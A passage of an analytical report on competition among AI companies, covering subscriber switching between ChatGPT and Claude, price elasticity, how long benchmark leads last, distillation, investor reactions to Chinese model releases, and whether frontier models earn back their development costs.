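YipitData's panel covers the months after that release. Among the 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 72.5% still paid for ChatGPT in June and about 92% still paid for Claude. The ChatGPT figure was eight percentage points lower than among people who had paid only for ChatGPT. A quarter of the people who had paid for both kept only Claude, while 5% kept only ChatGPT. Because they already subscribed to Claude, these people were not typical ChatGPT customers, and they made up only about 6% of the ChatGPT customers in the panel.

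Subscribers also get their AI provider's new models automatically. On OpenRouter, most of the token usage of new Claude models came from older Claude models. Upgrades within one company don't appear in card data, which makes switching between companies easier to see.

### Paying for two services at once

Some people pay for several services instead of choosing one. Michigan Public interviewed a user named Plessas who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini and expects to add Claude within a year. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer who runs a nonprofit that tracks autonomous AI systems, told Lisa that advanced users keep several subscriptions the way a mechanic keeps several kinds of screwdriver.

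Egan and colleagues find that multi-homing, or subscribing to more than one service at once, is common among paying customers but has declined as the services have become more capable. A customer who paid one company for writing and another for coding might drop one subscription once both services do both jobs well. This decline should make price competition fiercer, because companies that could both have sold to the same customer now have to compete for a single subscription.

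Surveys can give the impression that almost everyone uses several services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a study by independent researchers, surveyed 388 users of chat assistants in late 2025. Among the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82% had used at least two services in the past six months and 53% had used at least three. The study concludes that users treat the services as interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible.

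The answers don't fully support that conclusion. Respondents came mainly from online forums about AI and technology, and four in five used an assistant almost every day. The question also covered free use, which doesn't show whether a person would move a paid subscription. Respondents did see differences between the services. On technical work they rated Claude 4.00 out of 5 and Gemini 3.19, a statistically significant gap, though overall satisfaction was almost identical for Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78).

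### Taste for AI and taste for one company

If people who pay for ChatGPT are much more likely than others to pay for Claude, they may just like AI and buy a lot of it. The two products may also be complements, meaning that having one makes the other more useful. The difference matters for competition because a price cut on Claude could bring ChatGPT more customers if the products are complements, but would take customers away if they are substitutes that appeal to the same people.

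One month of payments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because either could lead people to pay for two services. Egan and colleagues therefore used the same people's payments over many months in a statistical model of demand, which they adapted from one that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. A customer who pays for ChatGPT from January to June and for Claude from July to December clearly has a lasting taste for AI, but she drops one service when she takes up the other, as people do with substitutes. If another customer pays for both in the spring, neither in the summer and both again in the autumn, her subscriptions start and stop together, which points to complements or to a need for AI that comes and goes.

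The model uses patterns like these across the whole sample to estimate how strongly each consumer likes AI in general, how much they favour a particular company, and how much a second service is worth to someone who already has one. By these estimates, people differ a great deal in their taste for AI but much less in their taste for particular companies. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between consumers' tastes for OpenAI and Anthropic, close to the maximum of 1, which means that people who like ChatGPT more than others do also tend to like Claude more.

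A high correlation doesn't prove that the services are substitutes, since people who like bread also tend to like butter. The evidence for substitution is the model's third estimate, that a second service is worth less to someone who already has one and that this effect has grown. Together, the two results suggest that the customers OpenAI would lose by raising its price would still want an AI service and like Claude nearly as much as ChatGPT.

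The model's estimate of the price elasticity is about 4.6, so a company that raised its price by 1% would lose about 4.6% of its customers. Kitson and 凤凰网 both report this as a 46% loss after a 10% rise, which assumes that each further 1% drives away the same number of people. If each instead drives away the same percentage of the remaining customers, the loss is about 36%.

Under the markup rule, an elasticity of 4.6 implies a margin of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price. On a $20 subscription, the company would keep about $4.35 a month after paying $15.65 to serve the customer. Based on the retention figures, a new ChatGPT customer makes between seven and eight payments in the first year, which would leave about $32 toward development, offices and other costs.

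This margin is what customers' behaviour would allow, and the companies' real margins may differ. If serving an average subscriber costs only $8 a month, the rule puts the most profitable price at about $10, so a company charging $20 should earn more by cutting its price. No company cut the price of its main plan while the data were being collected. Either subscribers cost more to serve than that, or the companies were avoiding a price war, or customers are less sensitive to price than the model suggests. Costs may well be rising. Yumei Dou of the investment company InAI Capital told Lisa that use per customer is surging while competition keeps the price down.

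The elasticity estimate itself is open to some doubt. ChatGPT's $20 price didn't change during the period, so hardly any customers in the records faced a price rise for it. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on other price differences and on the model's assumptions about how people choose.

Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. ChatGPT would lose 35% of these customers, or 57% counting those who would move to a cheaper plan. An elasticity of 4.6 would imply a loss of about 64%. The group was small and people don't always do what they say, but these subscribers were also sensitive to price, although only a fifth chose a competitor.

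Egan and colleagues conclude that companies will have little power over prices, and consumers will get most of the benefit, unless one company's models become much better than the others'. In their economic model, consumers respond strongly to quality, so a company whose rivals couldn't match its AI model would be able to charge more.

### What keeps people paying

Many subscribers stay because they don't think about cancelling. Einav and colleagues tested this using payments from 2017 to 2021. Subscriptions normally renew each month if the subscriber does nothing, but when a card expires or its owner loses it, subscriptions charged to that card usually stop unless the owner enters the new card's details.

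The ten services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% a month around a card replacement. Replacing a card didn't make the service any worse, so the extra people who left had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted. The economists checked that these people hadn't moved their spending to another account, and found that grocery and petrol spending on the new cards returned to its old level.

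The economists then estimated how often subscribers actively decide to stay. On average, only 18% did so in a given month, or about one decision per subscriber every five and a half months. This raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% compared with customers deciding every month, and by between 14% and 230% for individual services. At the most extreme service, people stayed for 14.2 months on average but would have stayed for 3.9 months if they had paid attention. A version of the model in which cancelling is a nuisance fits the data almost as well and puts the average revenue increase at 120%. The economists think inattention is the more important cause but can't prove it from card records.

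AI subscribers seem to think about their subscriptions, at least at first. Among new customers, 23% of OpenAI's and 35% of Anthropic's leave within a month, so at least that many must have made a decision. But those who remain for a year may include many who have stopped noticing the charge. If so, retention rates overstate how satisfied customers are, and a low rate is more worrying for the company. Inattention also helps a company with a worse model, because customers who aren't thinking about ChatGPT won't compare it with Claude.

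Habit can keep people with the first service they tried. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 72% of ChatGPT users had started with it, and they rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come from another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to people preferring what they know. It may also be that people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had already left, so the survey reached only the satisfied ones. Those who came from another assistant may also have used ChatGPT as a second choice for a few tasks.

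Others stay because they are attached to the way a particular model writes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only, which gave users who were attached to it a reason to pay.

The protest doesn't show how many people would have cancelled. It is compatible with the finding that most consumers only weakly prefer one company, since a small minority with strong feelings can complain loudly without changing the average much. The protesters were also more loyal to GPT-4o than to OpenAI, which has since withdrawn the model from ChatGPT. While GPT-4o was available, OpenAI charged them the same $20 as everyone else, so their attachment could make them stay longer but didn't make them pay more.

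## How long a lead lasts

The claim that leads are short can refer to how long one model ranks first, how long rivals take to match what it can do, or how long its maker stays among the leading companies. These can differ widely. A company that releases a slightly better model every month may never lose first place, even though none of its models leads for longer than a month.

### How long a model ranks first

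The Artificial Analysis index now combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Twelve days later Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, according to the headline of ifanr's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026).

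Fable 5.2 scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and no model has overtaken it since. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on 17 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. A Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison described gives scores of 61 for Neon and 60 for Carbon.

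Carbon's twelve days in first place meant little to most customers, because Google had opened the model only to selected users and it led Opus 5.5 by a single point. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis listed both models one point higher than in October, so scores can shift by as much as Carbon's lead. The ranking also leaves out cost. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per test task, more than three times Carbon's $7.76, so a buyer who cares about price may never consider Fable the leader.

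Companies also replace their own models quickly. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Sol for seven days in September before replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same token price, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol followed seven weeks later. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after opening its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to paying users. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes Google's flagship as staying fresh for just 15 days.

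Models used to hold first place for much longer. Demirer and colleagues tracked the highest score on an earlier version of the index from October 2022 to December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each held the top score for roughly a year. From about April 2024, the lead changed hands more often and was usually smaller.

Usage also shifts quickly between models. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and 20% four months earlier, and ten months earlier none of them existed. Some of that shift is customers moving from one Claude model to the next, so Anthropic keeps them. But Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

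### How long rivals take to match a model

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it led GPT-6 Astra by eight points. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cut the gap to three points. OpenAI can't have trained a model in eight days, so it must have had this one nearly ready. The time between two releases is therefore a poor measure of how far behind a rival's research is.

Whether one model has matched another also depends on the tests. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same index score, 53. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

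The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure because researchers have tracked it for years. They usually take a score that a closed model reached first and count the months until an open-weight model matches it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that DeepSeek's R1 matched it 4.3 months later.

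The research organisation Epoch AI applies this idea to an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag in mid-June on the Artificial Analysis index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher, and no one yet knew how long an open-weight model would take to match it.

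The lag is longer on harder or more private tests. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the October figure for cybersecurity is six to seven months, and the September figure for judging photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture is about seven. Companies can train on public benchmark questions, on purpose or by accident, so a model may do better on those than on a customer's own work. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also describes ways that tests can overstate the gap. People who run private tests on Chinese open-weight models often use outside hosts, some of which may run the models badly. Testers also usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

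When the index changed in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from three points to twelve. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new score. The new index also spreads models out more in general. For example, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 to 20 points. But doubling a three-point gap gives only six, so much of the increase probably reflects abilities that the old tests missed.

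Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model twelve points behind, wasn't yet available to download. The best downloadable model scored 32, which is 26 points below Opus 5.5 and lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. A company can be half a year behind overall and still match its competitors in the kind of work a customer needs.

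### Why leads shrink

Some companies publish their methods. DeepSeek released a technical report on how it trained the model underlying R1, and scientists reviewed a later paper on R1 itself. Nvidia publishes the training data and recipes for some of its open-weight models, according to Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek matched o1-preview in little more than four months. Knowing that a method works may have been enough to get others looking for it.

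Researchers also take what they know to other companies. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Jeff Dean, its former chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, was leaving to found a laboratory, Discovery Loop, with three senior colleagues. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, listed many earlier departures, including an engineer who left Google for OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Codex, and treated them as a sign that Google was finished at the frontier. Carbon ranked first less than twelve weeks later, so a company's models evidently don't get worse as soon as its best-known people leave. The damage may come later, or the knowledge may be spread across more people than outsiders assume.

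A company can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. The queries concerned coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 did best five months later.

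Taboga doubts that distillation copies everything. A student model learns from situations its teacher got into, but when the student makes a mistake it ends up in situations the teacher never faced, and nothing in its training shows it how to recover. Long jobs give it more chances to go wrong. If the chance of departing from the teacher's path is ε at each step, the chance of departing at least once in T steps is

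1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model trained by distillation has a 0.5% chance per step of straying from the examples it learned from, it will stray in about 10% of 20-step jobs and 63% of 200-step jobs. A model trained by trial and error, by contrast, has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Companies also hide most of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy, and slow down accounts that seem to be extracting answers in bulk. Distillation could therefore raise a model's benchmark scores by more than its ability to finish a day's work, which would be consistent with the wider gap on private tests.

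Finally, competitors can buy similar chips. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs), which could have given it a lasting advantage, but it sells them to rivals. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, but Moonshot still trained a model that ranked third in the world. However, it had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

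### The falling price of a given ability

When rivals match a model, the price of what it can do falls. To estimate how fast, researchers choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Demirer and colleagues grouped models into bands by score and tracked the lowest input price in each band. The price of ability equivalent to GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or more than thirtyfold a year. Nicolas cites slower estimates of tenfold a year from Andreessen Horowitz and about thirteenfold from Epoch AI. Furman's estimate is slower still, a fall of 70% a year, or a little over threefold.

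A price that falls thirteenfold a year halves about every three months, and at Furman's rate it halves about every seven. The estimates differ partly because they depend on which score the researcher picks, and a single very cheap model can set the price for a whole range of scores even if few people use it. The estimates probably overstate the price drop for customers with difficult work, since a small model that matches GPT-4 on a public test may do worse on a real job.

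OpenAI recently matched its own GPT-6 Astra with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in less than three months. Both score 57, but Sol costs about 15% as much per task. Comparing cost per task accounts for some models using many more tokens than others.

The most capable models haven't become cheaper. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026)). On the October tests, Fable 5.2 cost twice as much as Fable 5.1 and generated 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median. The average input price on OpenRouter also stayed close to $1 per million tokens in 2025, because customers kept moving to newer and better models as the old ones got cheaper. A lead can therefore be worth a lot while it lasts.

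### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of which companies investors expect to suffer when a new rival catches up. Taboga compares two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both came close to the best models of their day, but R1 was far cheaper, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Kimi K3 cost $15, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens, so running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost only 29% less.

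| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies took the largest losses. In January 2025 investors sold Nvidia, apparently because they thought cheap training would reduce demand for chips. In July 2026 shares in two other Chinese AI companies fell the most. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 arrived. Taboga concludes that investors saw R1 as news about the cost of making AI and Kimi K3 as news that there was another capable supplier.

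Taboga argues that open-weight models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling models, while Alibaba, Tencent and Google have other products and many customers. On this view, those products and customers matter more to an investor than a model's place in a ranking that changes every few weeks.

The evidence for this is suggestive, and Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of either release. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The comparison between Chinese companies is more convincing than the market totals, since a war is unlikely to explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost less than 1%. But Alibaba's small fall doesn't prove that its other businesses protect its AI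 business, because AI may be too small a part of Alibaba for bad news about its models to move the share price much.

A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the ranking. Some commentators suspect that US companies hold back finished models until a rival gets close, though Taboga knows of no public evidence for this. If it is true, the published rankings understate the US companies' lead.

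### How long a company stays in front

The models at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index change every few weeks, but they come from the same companies. In January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of each other (The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Google then took a four-point lead over Anthropic (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The table lists the 2026 leaders reported in these and the other sources. It leaves out scores because Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times.

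| When | First place | Maker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | The Decoder |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | The Decoder |
| April | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (tied) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Huxiu |
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | yaroslavvb |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Taboga |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 24/7 Wall St. |
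| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | ifanr |

These rankings are snapshots, so a rival could have led briefly between two of them. Even so, five different Anthropic models have ranked first since June. In them, the leading model changed every month or two, but Anthropic was in front for most of six months.

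A lab's place in the leading group is less secure than the table suggests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), Google was tied with OpenAI for first place in June 2025, when it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. It shared first place again in April 2026 but then fell behind. Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and never came out. In August, Kan and colleagues wrote that the company's chances of reaching the frontier again "have dropped to zero". By early September, Google's best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Argon put Google back among the top three at the end of September, and Carbon put it first a month later.

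Google was out of the leading group for about five months, and few companies could have afforded to catch up. Its parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and paid out $9.1 billion more cash than it took in. Much of that spending was for its cloud business, but a company that depended on selling models would have had trouble raising that much money while its best model ranked tenth.

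### Whether companies can keep a lead that models can't

Nicolas uses this pattern to argue that a company can stay ahead even if no single model does. The median time between new models from Anthropic and OpenAI is eight weeks, about half the time open-weight models need to catch up. Nicolas reports that the two companies take 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier, and that closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much per token as open-weight ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October.

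The growing premium is weaker evidence than it looks. Average prices fell for both kinds of model, by 57% for closed ones and 70% for open-weight ones. If customers moved bulk work such as translation to ever smaller open-weight models, the premium would grow even if customers valued frontier models no more than before. The 86% figure is better evidence that the leading companies are keeping their customers.

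However, staying in front doesn't guarantee a profit. If three companies are always within a few points of one another, each may stay in the leading group for years while competition holds prices near cost. The argument works only if the leading companies' models differ enough to keep some customers loyal, or if there are very few companies.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that very few companies may end up developing frontier models. Developing one takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and skilled labour however many customers it has, so a company with more customers has a lower cost per customer. The same model can also serve many different uses. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading companies when they wrote, but expected these economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration.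 They also worried that the market might tip towards a single company, and that companies which control chips or popular software could use them to favour their own models.

Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, while the number of open-weight makers kept growing, reaching 75. Since 2023, US companies have made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

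Moonshot is the best evidence against the argument. In June 2026 it had annual revenue of about $300 million, far less than Alphabet spends in a quarter, and a month later its model ranked third in the world. A company that size can evidently get close to the frontier. But Moonshot may have done so partly by learning from the leaders, which would help it follow them more than overtake them. Nobody has yet shown that a company with its resources can stay in first place.

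### Whether AI research by AI could widen the lead

A lead could grow if the best models sped up research at the companies that made them. If a company is four months ahead of a rival and both progress at the same rate, the gap stays at four months. If the leader's model speeds up research so that the company makes fifteen months' progress in twelve, the gap grows to seven months after a year, and a still better model could widen it further.

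The argument for a lasting lead assumes that the leader has something its rival can't get. Companies sell their best models, so a rival can often use the same model for its own research a few weeks after the leader does. The leader gains most if it uses a model internally for months before selling it, or has many more chips to run the experiments the model proposes.

Models have become good enough at research for companies to treat AI self-improvement as a practical matter. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)). The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as help equal to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. But OpenAI started selling Astra as soon as it announced the model,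 at $8 per million input tokens, so other laboratories could buy much of the same help. Kan and colleagues thought Google would keep falling behind partly because it wasn't committed enough to AI self-improvement, and Carbon's score in October also counts against that view.

The best evidence of a widening lead would be rivals falling steadily further behind, in months, on the same private tests. Another sign would be a company staying first while each of its main rivals released a new flagship without narrowing the gap. How long a single model stays first is a poor measure, because frequent releases shorten that time even for a company that is pulling away.

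Neither sign has appeared among the leading companies. Google went from tenth place to first in two months. GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 by eight points, and OpenAI's next release made up five of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are falling further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown from three months to four. The lags in cybersecurity and visual reasoning are six to seven months, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index jumped from three points to twelve on a single day because the tests changed. Four months is also short for the Chinese companies that now make the best open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had never been less than four months behind and had once been fourteen.

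## Whether one model can earn back its development cost

A model pays for itself if

monthly revenue × gross margin × model life ≥ development cost

where revenue and margin are averages over the model's life. Higher sales or a longer life can make up for a thin margin, but improving one term often worsens another. Suppose a company sells tokens for $10 that cost it $4 to produce, and halves the price to win customers. Its gross profit on them drops from $6 to $1, so it has to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same amount.

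A model's revenue can also be higher than the revenue it adds for the company. When a customer moves from a company's old model to its new one at the same price, the new model's revenue rises but the company's total doesn't. In that case, the company gains from the new model only if the customer would otherwise have left.

### How long a model keeps earning

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* follows 62 frontier models on OpenRouter from early 2024 to October 2026. After its first few weeks on sale, the typical model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. The maker's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how interchangeable the calculation assumes one company's models are. Price cuts had almost no effect.

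Some models lose more revenue share to their own successors than to rivals. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, though rivals released comparable models in the same weeks.

If the market weren't growing, a model whose revenue halved every twelve weeks would earn only about 17 weeks' worth of its starting revenue over its whole life. A model that started at $500 million a month with a 60% margin would earn a total gross profit of about $1.2 billion. But OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold in a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year took in only 8% less per week than at the start, even though its share of the market was much smaller.

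OpenRouter grew faster than the big AI companies. Based on those companies' growth, the paper estimates that a model's revenue falls 67% to 78% in a year. If revenue declines at a steady rate, the model's lifetime revenue is about eight to eleven months of its starting revenue. Model life in the recovery condition therefore depends on how fast the market grows and how fast rivals improve.

How quickly a model loses users also depends on the work. In programming, a frontier model loses half its share of the tokens in nine weeks. In role-play (conversations with invented characters) it takes about seven months, and in translation the share doesn't fall during the first year. A company can keep a model in use longer by selling it for work that an older model does well enough, which is probably why so many of Datadog's customers were still using GPT-4o in 2026.

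A model's withdrawal date is a poor guide to how long it earns money. Companies typically stop serving a model sixteen months after release, but they usually announce its retirement at eleven months, when its share has already fallen to a fortieth of its peak.

### The claim that each model covers its own cost

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that their models are profitable even though their companies lose money. The claim, as summarised in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), is that each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company spends the surplus and more on the next, larger model.

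Amodei explained the idea to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a conversation that *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion in 2024 to train a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. The company therefore loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, even though each released model has brought in twice what it cost to train. Amodei says that with each new model the company is "founding another company that's much more expensive."

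Amodei acknowledged that he had left out the cost of inference. In an invented example that includes this cost, each model sells for one year and costs three times as much to develop as the one before. Its revenue is three times its development cost, at a gross margin of 50%, so it earns $1.50 of gross profit for every dollar spent on development.

| Year | Model on sale | Revenue | Gross profit | Development of the next model | Company's result |
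|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | $1 billion (A) | −$1 billion |
| 2 | A | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion (B) | −$1.5 billion |
| 3 | B | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion (C) | −$4.5 billion |
| 4 | C | $27 billion | $13.5 billion | $27 billion (D) | −$13.5 billion |

Model A makes a profit of $0.5 billion, B makes $1.5 billion and C makes $4.5 billion, but the company's losses roughly triple every year from the second year on. If the company had spent $9 billion on D, the same as on C, it would have made a profit of $4.5 billion in the fourth year.

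In general, let each model return *m* dollars of gross profit per dollar of development, and let each successor cost *g* times as much as the last. While a model that cost *C* is on sale, the company's result is

(m − g) × C

A model is profitable if *m* is above 1, but the company is profitable only if *m* is above *g*. If *m* is 1.5 and *g* is 3, every model makes money but the company loses more each year. In Amodei's example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 10.

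So a loss-making AI company could have profitable models, but its loss isn't evidence that it does. If *m* were 0.4, the company would also report growing losses, and they would continue after its spending stopped growing. Amodei chose his figures to explain the idea, so they don't show what *m* is for any real model.

### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI tried to estimate whether OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back its development cost. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. That includes GPT-5.1, the older GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and the API.

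They worked mostly from press reports. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, which gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month over GPT-5's four months. A reported 33% margin on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference that year, and they assigned a share of that to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue.

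| August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who sell and run the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

The gross profit is about $2 billion. Some smaller computing costs bring the margin to about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. Subtracting the other costs, except development, leaves an operating profit close to zero. The central estimate is a loss of 5% of revenue, with a likely range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. These figures leave out the payments OpenAI agreed to make to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of its revenue. Those payments would add about $1.2 billion to the loss, though Microsoft also pays some money to OpenAI.

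Sevilla and colleagues first published the study in January 2026 and revised it on 6 March, after getting new information from people familiar with the matter. They raised their estimate of inference costs, which lowered the gross margin. On $6 billion of revenue, every extra $300 million of inference costs lowers that margin by five percentage points. They also lowered their estimate of marketing costs by excluding inference for free users, which improved the operating margin but didn't affect the gross margin.

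They estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing power and $4.6 billion on staff. They attribute to GPT-5 the spending between April, when OpenAI released its previous major reasoning model, o3, and GPT-5's release in August. That came to about $5 billion, and the gross profit that followed was $2 billion. By this estimate *m* was about 0.4, so OpenAI didn't recover GPT-5's development cost while it was the main model.

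Sevilla and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At $1.5 billion of revenue a month and a gross margin of 30% to 33%, OpenAI earns $450 million to $500 million of gross profit a month. It would have needed 10 to 11 months to earn $5 billion, but GPT-5 had only four. Earning that much in four months would have required a gross margin of about 83%, above the 60% to 80% that the study gives as typical for software companies.

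The study also includes a calculation that counts GPT-5.2 as part of the same model. This adds three months of sales and about $2 billion in gross profit, for a total of $4 billion, but it also raises development costs to over $7 billion. The study suggests that another three months might be enough to break even. That looks optimistic, because three months at February's $700 million would bring gross profit to only about $6 billion, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 by early March.

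### How much the GPT-5 result depends on its assumptions

The $5 billion estimate looks slightly high. The study assumes that OpenAI's development spending grew 2.3-fold over a year, and puts 35% of the 2025 total between 16 April and 7 August. At that growth rate, those 113 days should account for about 29% of the total, or $4.3 billion. GPT-5 would then have needed about nine months to break even, or a 72% margin to do so in four months.

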